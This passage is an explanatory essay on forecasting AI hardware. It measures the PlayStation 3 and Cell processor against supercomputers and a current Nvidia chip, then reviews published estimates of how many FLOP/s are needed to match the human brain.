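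Brian Atkins (2001) shared a news report of the announcement on a mailing list the same day, in a post titled *Teraflops consumer chips by 2006*. Atkins ran the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His post included a comment from "Eliezer", almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute with him the year before. Yudkowsky thought that, if the report was true, a medium-sized research project would certainly be able to afford the computing power needed for "true AI" by some time between 2005 and 2007. He added that he meant the hardware, not the software.

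The comment doesn't estimate the brain's computing power or give a budget. Robert Bradbury's *TECH* (2002), another mailing-list post, comes closer to a full calculation. Bradbury expected game consoles to reach about a trillion FLOP/s by 2005 and put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s. On those numbers, a thousand consoles would match a brain and cost well under a million dollars.

The PlayStation 3, released in 2006, is a good test of how reliable the C in the formula is. It had a fixed public price and several research groups measured it carefully, yet one could put its speed anywhere from 11 billion to 2 trillion FLOP/s.

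### Four speeds for one console

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 for about $600, according to *Limitations of the PlayStation 3 for High Performance Cluster Computing* (Buttari, Dongarra and Kurzak, 2007). Its speeds are easiest to compare in GFLOP/s (billions of FLOP/s) and TFLOP/s (trillions).

When Sony unveiled the console in 2005, it put its performance at 2 TFLOP/s. About 1.8 TFLOP/s of that came from the graphics chip, mostly from circuits that could do only one job, such as blending the colours of a surface. The programmable part of the chip could do a few hundred GFLOP/s. Sony let owners install Linux, but a layer of its software called the hypervisor blocked Linux programs from using the graphics chip, so researchers couldn't use even the programmable part.

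The Cell had one ordinary processor core, which mostly directed the work, and eight simpler cores that did the arithmetic. In every cycle, each of the eight could multiply four pairs of 32-bit numbers and add four more numbers to the results, which is eight FLOP. At 3.2 billion cycles a second, this comes to 25.6 GFLOP/s per core and 204.8 GFLOP/s for all eight. *Scientific Computing Kernels on the Cell Processor* (Williams, Shalf and colleagues, 2008) gives the same peak for the full chip.

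The console's owner could use only six of the chip's eight cores. Sony disabled one so that it could sell chips with a defective core, and reserved another for the console's own software. *The PlayStation 3 for high-performance scientific computing* (Kurzak, Buttari and colleagues, 2008) describes the chip as otherwise identical to the one in IBM's expensive servers. At 25.6 GFLOP/s each, the six usable cores provide a total of 153.6 GFLOP/s.

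These speeds are for 32-bit numbers. Most scientific programs use 64-bit numbers, for which the Cell was far slower. A 64-bit instruction handled two pairs of numbers instead of four, and after starting one, a core had to wait six cycles before it could start anything else. Four FLOP every seven cycles is 1.83 GFLOP/s per core, a fourteenth of the 32-bit speed. The full chip could do 14.6 GFLOP/s and the console's six cores about 11. Williams and colleagues thought the 64-bit circuits were obviously an afterthought, since games have little use for them.

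The table shows how many consoles would reach Bradbury's 10^15 FLOP/s on each count, and what they would cost at $600 each.

| What counts as the console's speed | GFLOP/s | Consoles for 10^15 FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's figure for the whole system | 2,000 | 500 | $300,000 |
| Cell with eight cores, 32-bit peak | 204.8 | 4,900 | $2.9 million |
| Six cores open to Linux, 32-bit peak | 153.6 | 6,500 | $3.9 million |
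| Six cores open to Linux, 64-bit peak | 11 | 91,000 | $55 million |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 180, or 7.5 doublings. At two years per doubling, a forecaster who used Sony's figure would expect human-level hardware 15 years earlier than one who used the 64-bit peak, even if both used the same budget, trend and estimate of the brain's computing power.

For AI, the 32-bit figure is probably the fairest of the four, because neural networks tolerate low precision. But the Cell's 32-bit arithmetic was less accurate than that of ordinary processors. It always rounded towards zero, so its errors accumulated instead of partly cancelling. In *Architectural Considerations for a 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous HPC*, a presentation about the US Air Force Research Laboratory's computers, Richard Linderman reports a test in which a Cell and an Intel Xeon each multiplied a million pairs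 of numbers and added up the products. The Xeon's 32-bit answers were accurate to about 19 bits on average, or one part in 500,000, and the Cell's to fewer than 10 bits, or about one part in 800.

The 2001 announcement was accurate about timing but too optimistic about speed. The Cell's peak 32-bit speed was a fifth of a teraflop. The PlayStation 4, released in 2013, was the first PlayStation with more than a teraflop of programmable arithmetic, at 1.84 TFLOP/s.

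Whether Sony and its partners kept their promise about Deep Blue also depends on the measure. Deep Blue scored 11.4 GFLOP/s on Linpack in 1997, about the same as the console's 64-bit peak, though the console was much faster at 32 bits. But Deep Blue relied on 480 custom chips to generate and evaluate chess positions, and Linpack does not use those chips.

### ASCI Red and its predecessors

Supercomputers offer a better comparison than Deep Blue because they were built for general 64-bit arithmetic. The Cray-2 of 1985 was the fastest machine of its day. The Connection Machine CM-5 at Los Alamos headed the first TOP500 list in June 1993. Intel built ASCI Red for Sandia National Laboratories from 7,264 Pentium Pro processors, a chip also used in office computers. In June 1997 it headed the list as the first machine to exceed a teraflop on Linpack. The speeds of the CM-5 and ASCI Red below come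 from Tom's Hardware's *23 Years Of Supercomputer Evolution* (2016). The supercomputer prices are approximate, and none of the prices are adjusted for inflation.

| Machine | Year | Price | Power | Memory | 64-bit peak (GFLOP/s) | Linpack (GFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-2 | 1985 | $17 million | about 195 kW | 2 GB | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| CM-5, 1,024 processors | 1993 | $30 million | no reliable figure | 32 GB | 131 | 59.7 |
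| ASCI Red | 1997 | $55 million | 850 kW | about 600 GB | 1,453 | 1,068 |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | $600 | about 0.11 kW | 0.25 GB | 11 | – |

The power given for ASCI Red is from its final, upgraded version, and excludes cooling.

The PlayStation 3's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic is about a hundredth of ASCI Red's Linpack score and 1/132 of ASCI Red's peak. Sony's figure of 2 TFLOP/s for the console is 1.9 times ASCI Red's Linpack score, but that figure is a peak, mostly for fixed graphics operations, while the Linpack score is a measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

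It would take 132 consoles, costing about $79,000, to match the 64-bit peak of ASCI Red, which cost $55 million nine years earlier. That is a 700-fold improvement in performance per dollar, or a doubling roughly every year. With Sony's figure, the improvement would be 126,000-fold, or a doubling about every six months. A trend fitted to these two machines alone could give either rate, depending on which performance figure is used.

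Sony sold the PlayStation 3 at a loss, which improved its price-performance. The research firm iSuppli estimated that the $600 model cost Sony about $840 to make. Sony expected to recover the difference by selling games, which a laboratory running Linux on the console would not buy. Gamers therefore subsidized some of the console's price-performance.

The PlayStation 3 falls furthest behind in memory. The Cray-2 had about one byte of memory for each FLOP/s of peak speed, and ASCI Red had 0.4 bytes. The PlayStation 3 had about 0.002 bytes for each FLOP/s of its 32-bit speed. It was six times as fast as a Cray-2 in 64-bit arithmetic but had an eighth of the memory, so some problems from 1985 would not fit in it.

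On the other hand, the console's 64-bit peak understates its speed on some 64-bit problems. A program can solve a set of equations in fast 32-bit arithmetic, use 64-bit arithmetic to check how far off the answer is, and correct it, repeating the last two steps until the answer is accurate enough. Nearly all the operations are then 32-bit. Linderman planned to try Linpack this way on the Air Force's consoles. TOP500's mixed-precision test, which produced the higher of El Capitan's two scores, allows the same method.

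### What happened when researchers linked consoles

A single console was too small for most research, but many could be connected. Buttari and colleagues tried this with four. They found the price very attractive, but the console's network connection and memory could not keep up with its cores.

The console had a gigabit Ethernet port like an ordinary PC's, which in principle carries a billion bits a second. Sony's hypervisor, which sat between Linux and the port, slowed it to at most 60% of that. At 600 million bits a second, about 19 million 32-bit numbers can arrive each second. The six cores can do 153.6 billion operations in that time, so keeping them fully used takes about 8,000 operations on each number that arrives.

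Few calculations use each number so heavily, but multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers) can. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n^3 operations on 2n^2 numbers, or n operations per number, so large enough matrices will keep any processor busy.

Buttari and colleagues modelled how large the matrices had to be for calculating to take as long as sending data between consoles. Keller sets out the equations in a student review of their paper, also titled *Limitations of the PlayStation 3 for High Performance Cluster Computing*. Each of the four consoles holds a quarter of each n by n matrix and sends copies of its part to the others while it calculates. Sending time grows with n^2 and calculating time with n^3. At the speeds above, the two are equal when n is about 16,400. But each console would then have to hold three blocks of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, two for the matrices it is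 multiplying and one for the result. These take about 800 MB, and the console had 256 MB. With the largest matrices that fit, the cores would be idle more than 40% of the time.

In 64-bit arithmetic the network would have kept up easily, but only because the cores were so slow.

Dennis Fitzgerald and Barnell, in *Large Matrix-Matrix Multiply on PS3 clusters*, got around the shortage of memory by splitting the result into blocks of 4,096 by 8,192 numbers and keeping only one block, which took up 134 MB, in a console's memory. The console read thin strips of the first matrix from its own hard disk and received thin strips of the second over the network. Each number from the network was used in 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, just over the 8,000 operations needed. Multiplying one pair of strips took about 56 milliseconds at full speed, and fetching the next pair took about as long,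 so the console could do both at once. Linderman reports over 80% of peak speed on large matrices with this method.

The matrix program worked because its designers knew in advance which numbers the cores would need and when. Working this out was also the main difficulty in programming the Cell. An ordinary processor automatically copies data that a program is likely to need next into a small, fast memory called a cache. The Cell's eight cores had no cache. Each could work only on data in its own 256 KB of memory, which also had to hold the program, and the programmer had to write instructions for every transfer in and out.

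Williams and colleagues recorded how much work it took to program the chip. Their first program multiplied a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a list of numbers. It was 600 lines long and took about a month, including the time to learn how the chip worked. Next they wrote two versions of a calculation that updates each point of a grid from its neighbours. These took a week and about 250 lines each, plus 200 shared lines. On an ordinary processor, the same calculation takes 15 lines. By then they were experienced enough to write a 32-bit version in a day, and it ran at over 65 GFLOP/s, about a third of the peak for eight cores.

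Peak speed can also understate a chip's performance. In 64-bit arithmetic, the full Cell's peak was only about three times that of the AMD and Intel server processors that Williams and colleagues tested. But Berkeley Lab, where they worked, reported that the Cell was eight times faster on average in an earlier round of the same tests, which also included 32-bit programs. The Cell's main memory supplied data four times as fast as the AMD and Intel processors' memory, and programmers could schedule the transfers so that its cores rarely waited. The comparison did favour the Cell by using small programs that experts had tuned by hand.

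### The Air Force's consoles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, built the largest console clusters. Linderman's presentation includes a series of the laboratory's machines, beginning with an Intel Paragon, a supercomputer from the early 1990s.

| Machine | GFLOP/s per $1 million | GFLOP/s per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Paragon | 12 | 2.5 |
| SKY computer with PowerPC chips | 200 | 71 |
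| Xeon servers with reprogrammable chips | 81,000 | – |
| 336 PlayStation 3s | 147,000 | 1,510 |
| Planned cluster of consoles and graphics chips | 250,000 | 1,660 |

The third machine's figure counts operations of any kind, not just floating-point ones, so it isn't comparable with the others. The other machines' performance per dollar spans a factor of about 21,000. A larger Paragon led the TOP500 list in June 1994, according to Tom's Hardware. If the series runs from about that year to 2010, performance per dollar doubled every 1.1 years.

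Much of this comes from the choice of precision. Linderman's plan for the last machine had 2,016 consoles, 168 Nvidia Tesla graphics cards and 84 Xeon servers, for about $2 million. In 64-bit arithmetic, the consoles would contribute 22 TFLOP/s, the graphics cards 14 and the servers about 16, assuming they run at half their 32-bit speed, for a total of about 53 TFLOP/s. This is roughly a tenth of the advertised 500. The Paragon's chips lost much less speed at 64 bits. Using the 64-bit total for the last machine gives a doubling time of 1.4 years.

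The cost figures are better than most because they cover whole systems. The cluster of 336 consoles cost $361,000, but the consoles made up only 37% of that, at about $400 each. The rest went on items such as the 14 servers that controlled the consoles. Counting only the consoles would have understated the cluster's cost by a factor of nearly three.

The laboratory completed the larger machine, the Condor Cluster, in late 2010. *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010) reports that Condor contained 1,716 consoles, ran at about 500 TFLOP/s and cost $2 million. Mark Barnell, who directed the project, put the cheapest comparable supercomputers at $50 million to $80 million, which would make Condor 25 to 40 times cheaper. If those were conventional machines with 500 TFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic, Condor was only about 2.5 to 4 times cheaper per FLOP/s at that precision.

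Barnell also ranked Condor about 35th in the world. In November 2010 a computer needed 31 TFLOP/s on Linpack to make the TOP500. Condor's 64-bit peak was around 50 TFLOP/s, and sustained speeds are lower, so on the ordinary Linpack test it would have placed near the bottom of the list, if it made the list at all. Barnell said he hadn't built it to compete with general-purpose machines. His team chose the hardware to suit a few particular programs, and it did run those at a low price.

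Linderman's presentation gives speeds for several of these programs, and Fitzgerald and Barnell cite a result for small matrices by Daniel Hackenberg of the Dresden University of Technology. All the programs use 32-bit arithmetic.

| Program | GFLOP/s per console | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Small matrices, one console | 153 | 99% |
| Large matrices, 12 consoles | over 123 | over 80% |
| "Brain-state-in-a-box" neural model | 108 | 70% |
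| Recognising printed text | 75 | 49% |
| Forming images from radar signals | 60 | 39% |
| Model of the visual cortex, calculation only | 26 | 17% |
| The same, including messages between consoles | 3 | 2% |

The chip worked best on programs that repeated the same arithmetic on a compact block of data. The brain-state-in-a-box model does this by repeatedly multiplying a short list of numbers by a matrix until the list settles into one of several stored patterns. Making the model run well on the chip still took 12 staff-weeks. Radar imaging also suits the chip, because a program can calculate each pixel separately. The Air Force's version ran over 300 times faster than the original Xeon code, although some of that gain must have come from rewriting the code.

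The model of the visual cortex performed worst, which matters for comparing consoles with brains. It simulated the primary visual cortex, about 1% of the whole cortex by Linderman's estimate, on 196 consoles. In each cycle, a console did 157 million operations in about 6 milliseconds. The full cycle took 51 milliseconds, mainly because the control servers had to send each console its piece of the image in turn. Dividing 157 million by 0.051 seconds gives the 3 GFLOP/s per console in the last row. Linderman expected to remove most of the delay by broadcasting the image to all the consoles at once. If that worked, the model would run several times faster, though the consoles' peak speed would stay the same.

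In March 2010, before Condor was finished, Sony announced a PlayStation 3 update that would remove the option to install Linux, citing security. Laboratories could choose not to install the update on their existing clusters, but newer consoles came with it, so they could no longer easily replace one that broke.

### Roadrunner and Folding@home

IBM also sold a version of the Cell for scientists, the PowerXCell 8i. Williams and colleagues had proposed a small change to the original design that would have let each core start a 64-bit instruction every two cycles instead of every seven, raising the chip's 64-bit peak from 14.6 to 51.2 GFLOP/s. The PowerXCell 8i could start one every cycle and had a peak of 108.8 GFLOP/s, including the ordinary core. It also supported far more memory. A server with two of these chips and 32 GB of memory ran Linpack at 170.7 GFLOP/s, 78% of its peak.

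IBM built Roadrunner for Los Alamos National Laboratory with more than 12,000 PowerXCell chips. In 2008 it became the first computer to pass 10^15 FLOP/s on Linpack, reaching 1.026 × 10^15. Roadrunner paired each Cell with one core of an AMD Opteron, an ordinary server processor. The Opterons ran the operating system, handled most of the communication and passed the heavy arithmetic to the Cells, which supplied nearly all the speed. Programmers had to write separate code for the Opteron, for the Cell's ordinary core and for its eight arithmetic cores.

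Roadrunner cost over $100 million, so it delivered less than 10 TFLOP/s per million dollars. Condor's advertised figure two years later was 250 TFLOP/s per million dollars, but Roadrunner's figure is based on measured speed. The two machines used closely related chips, and most of the extra money spent on Roadrunner went on fast 64-bit arithmetic, plenty of memory and a much faster network, which the consoles lacked.

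Folding@home, a Stanford University project that simulates how proteins fold, runs on idle computers that volunteers lend over the internet. PlayStation 3 owners could join from March 2007, and their consoles helped the project pass 10^15 FLOP/s that September, months before Roadrunner did. Each machine downloads a piece of a simulation, works on it for hours and sends back a result, so a slow connection hardly matters. The same consoles could not have run Linpack at anything near that speed, because machines running Linpack have to exchange data constantly.

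Totals for volunteer projects are also easy to misread. A widely repeated figure for March 2011 is 8.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s from about 27,000 active consoles. That would be 300 GFLOP/s per console, nearly twice the 32-bit peak of six cores. The total probably includes other computers in the project or is based on a different way of counting operations.

### Against a current AI chip

Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, resembles the Cell more than the chips in ASCI Red. It is a mass-produced chip with very fast low-precision arithmetic, and 64-bit arithmetic was again a low priority in its design. The table compares its peak speeds with the console's. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the B300, so the last two columns assume $40,000, which would have bought 67 consoles in 2006. The Cell's floating-point arithmetic was no faster below 32 bits, so the lower rows repeat the console's 32-bit speed.

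| Precision | PlayStation 3 (GFLOP/s) | B300 (GFLOP/s) | Ratio per machine | Ratio per dollar | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 11 | about 1,300 | 120 | 1.8 | 23 years |
| 32-bit | 153.6 | about 75,000 | 490 | 7 | 7 years |
| 16-bit | 153.6 | about 2,250,000 | 15,000 | 220 | 2.4 years |
| 4-bit | 153.6 | 14,000,000 | 91,000 | 1,400 | 1.8 years |

Sony sold the console below cost and Nvidia sells its chips at a large profit, so all the ratios per dollar understate the improvement in the technology. The 16-bit row still fits well with the doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years that the longer GPU series support. The 64-bit row shows almost no progress in 19 years, and at that precision one B300 is slightly slower than ASCI Red was in 1997.

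Memory has improved less than 16-bit arithmetic. The B300 has 288 GB of memory, about 1,100 times as much as the console, and reads from it about 300 times as fast, but its 16-bit arithmetic is 15,000 times as fast as the console's 32-bit arithmetic. To run at its peak speed, the console had to do 24 operations on each 32-bit number it fetched from main memory, while the B300 has to do about 560 on each 16-bit number.

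## How much computation the brain is worth

The formula also needs an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. These estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43, a far wider spread than in any of the hardware figures. The highest is a rough estimate of the computation needed to simulate the random behaviour of every molecule in a brain, and nobody believes a machine needs that much to think. Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how much of the biology a computer would have to reproduce.

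The most detailed review is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, given the right software, for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. He considered four ways to find one:

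- Model the brain's cells and synapses in just enough detail to reproduce what they do.
- Find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up.
- Work out the most computation that the brain's energy supply could support.
- Infer the brain's computation from how fast it moves information around.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's estimate uses the second approach. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons. It processes the image that falls on it and sends the results to the brain along the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, took each fibre to carry one simple fact about one patch of the image, such as the presence of an edge or of movement. He knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The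 retina seems to process about ten images a second, so matching it takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the brain's volume at 100,000 times the retina's, which gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain. By the conversion that Grace used, that is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

This is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that would do the combined job of about a thousand neurons without imitating each one.

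The estimate depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume by Moravec's figures, but only 1,000 times as many neurons, and scaling by neurons would give 10^12 instructions per second. Carlsmith also considered mass, synapses and energy use, and found scaling factors from 10^3 to 10^6. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 instructions per second.

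Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to changes in lighting. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict the signals in the optic nerve. Carlsmith's rough estimate is that a network of this kind for the whole retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this estimate up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

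These networks predict responses to natural images better than other models, but they may use far more computation than the task requires. Simpler models can also predict retinal cells' responses almost as well as the cells' own earlier responses do. Carlsmith cites a talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister about a model that does little more than take a weighted sum of the incoming light and apply a nonlinear function to it. Its predictions for a natural film had a correlation of 80% with the cells' responses. When the researchers showed the film again, the cells' responses had a correlation of 85 to 90% with their earlier ones.

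### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec tested his retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying these gives about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or 3 million MIPS, which is 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov were nearly equal at chess. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, so he took their match as support for the estimate.

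Nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency, which weakens Moravec's check. If the brain did 10^16 instructions per second, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would fit the match equally well, and it seems no less plausible for an organ that evolved to do other things. The check also assumes that Deep Blue's program was about as good as a chess program can be. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary PC and examining about 8 million positions a second, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. By Moravec's reasoning, the efficiency of a champion's brain would have fallen from 1/30 to about 1/800 in nine years.

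### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. He began with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

The estimate needs two more numbers, and Carlsmith called his own "very made-up". People recognise more things than the network does and are harder to fool, so in his middle case he assumed that matching them takes 100 times the network's computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumed that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by these shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His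 more extreme assumptions give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The calculation is more useful for working backward from an estimate to the assumption behind it. An estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex. Carlsmith took this as weak evidence that 10^17 is not far too low.

Other comparisons of this kind give similar results. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation at 10^14 calculations per second from a program that located sounds, and at 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation used 10^8 calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron. To be cautious, he rounded these results up to 10^16, the figure usually quoted from *The Singularity Is Near*. The engineer Eric Drexler compared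 several AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that computers with 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic capacity. All these comparisons use tasks that computers could already do, and the rest of the brain may be harder to match.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at each one and by the number of operations each spike counts as. The table shows estimates by Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle, Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom that Carlsmith reviewed, with Carlsmith's own in the last row.

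| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Value of a spike | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to an operation | 10^12 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits, each counted as an operation | about 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 |

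The four older estimates use the same method and differ mainly in their figures for synapses and spikes. Their rough agreement therefore isn't independent evidence, because if the method is wrong, all four are wrong.

Kurzweil also counted synapses in *The Singularity Is Near*. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and a reset time of five milliseconds, which lets each connection act 200 times a second. That gives about 10^16 synaptic events per second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover the complicated ways neurons combine their inputs, which gave an upper estimate of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating an individual personality. But 200 times a second is close to a maximum rate, and neurons usually fire much less often. Each spike uses energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of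 only about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings tend to show higher rates, but this may be because active neurons are easier to detect. By one estimate, over 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

Multiplying Kurzweil's number of connections by Carlsmith's firing rates gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arriving per second. Even at 1,000 calculations per spike, that is 10^16 to 10^17 calculations per second, at least 100 times less than Kurzweil's 10^19.

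Each spike that reaches a synapse might count as only one operation. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, which a program can represent by adding one number to another. One study found that synapses have at least 4.7 bits of distinguishable strengths, or about 26 levels, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. If so, the brain should be compared with the speeds of AI chips at low precision.

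The main reason to allow more FLOP per spike is that a spike's effect rises and fades over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to calculate this curve and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith used 100 FLOP per spike as his upper figure to cover Sarpeshkar's numbers and leave room for complications.

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. This may take substantial computation even though the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, because spikes are rare and a simulation may have to check every neuron about 1,000 times a second to see whether it is about to fire. The amount of computation then depends on the model of the neuron.

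| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses equations for the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. In 2003, Eugene Izhikevich designed a model that needs much less computation and argued that it reproduces the same kinds of firing. Carlsmith treated Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and the Hodgkin-Huxley model as probably more than the task requires. His range for firing decisions is therefore also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

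Learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain does it. In simple models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain learns as artificial neural networks do, by making many small corrections that reduce its errors, learning might take about as much computation as running the network. Carlsmith thought 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would be enough for learning, but he considered it one of the largest uncertainties. If every synapse needed an update every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would require 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second.

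The brain also sends signals without using ordinary synapses. Neurons release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and affect whole groups of cells. Other brain cells, called glia, are about as numerous as neurons and can influence them. These signals matter for behaviour, but most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides. Carlsmith therefore doubted that these signals would add much to the total and kept the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain as a whole.

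### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computation whole brain emulation would take at several levels of detail. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would. The table also gives some of their figures in H100-equivalents.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
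| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrophysiology: currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Metabolome: also the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

At a workshop in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked the participants how much detail an emulation would need. The consensus was somewhere between individual spikes and the metabolome, a range of seven orders of magnitude in the computation required. The participants were interested in brain emulation, so they may not have been typical of neuroscientists.

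The figures are rough. Carlsmith noticed that 10^18 for spikes doesn't seem to follow from the method used elsewhere in the table, since multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second gives 10^19.

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a network of spiking neurons is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range for the same kind of network and 1,000 times his preferred estimate. Much of the gap comes from how often the program updates its synapses. Updating 10^15 synapses 1,000 times a second takes 10^18 updates per second. If the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a second at most, it does 10^15 updates per second or fewer.

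Including the finer levels makes the estimate nearly useless for forecasting. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s for the brain, which puts the price of hardware to match it between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion. AI Impacts (2015) also acknowledged on its page of brain estimates that it had not investigated the question in detail and that some of the listed figures did not seem credible.

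### What 20 watts allows

The brain's energy use provides a possible upper limit. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules (Landauer's limit), so the brain, using 20 watts, can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic also erases bits. If each FLOP erased only 8 bits, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. Circuits that multiply numbers the way current chips do erase hundreds of bits per FLOP, and Carlsmith puts the limit for these at about 10^19 FLOP/s.

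This limit isn't a strict cap on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain doesn't do FLOPs. In principle, the brain could do some of its work reversibly, without erasing information, and a computer might then need many FLOPs to imitate a process that uses very little energy. Even so, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is well below the limit.

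In a 1998 study that Carlsmith cites, Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy for each bit they process. If the whole brain were equally inefficient, it would process between about 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^16 bits per second. This is close to the range that Carlsmith got by counting spikes, although bits are not equivalent to FLOPs.

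At the energy efficiency of Nvidia's B300, the brain's power budget of roughly 20 watts would support about 8 × 10^13 8-bit operations per second. If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations per second, the brain is about 12 times as efficient as the chip, which seems believable for an organ under strong evolutionary pressure to save energy. If it takes 10^21, the brain is about 12 million times as efficient.

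### How fast the brain moves information

A computer that can't move data quickly enough leaves its arithmetic circuits idle, as happened with the PlayStation clusters. AI Impacts therefore compared brains with computers in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. TEPS is the number of links a computer follows each second in a benchmark where it searches a large random network of points and links.

AI Impacts measured the brain's communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. It assumed 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives the brain 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. It found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS in eight leading supercomputers. A supercomputer that matched the brain's communication would therefore have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

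The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is weaker than the estimate of its TEPS. In effect, it counts each spike as 500 to 600 FLOP because that is how engineers happened to balance arithmetic and communication in their supercomputers. It is therefore poor evidence of how much arithmetic a spike is worth, but it does suggest that communication could cost more than arithmetic. By AI Impacts' figures, matching the brain's communication would have cost between $200 million and $7 billion in 2015, while 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $3 million.

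Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, reached a different conclusion from a rough estimate. He thought the brain looked no better at moving information than a single V100 chip, which might mean that it also computes no faster than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either argument closely and gave them little weight.

### Does a computer have to copy the biology?

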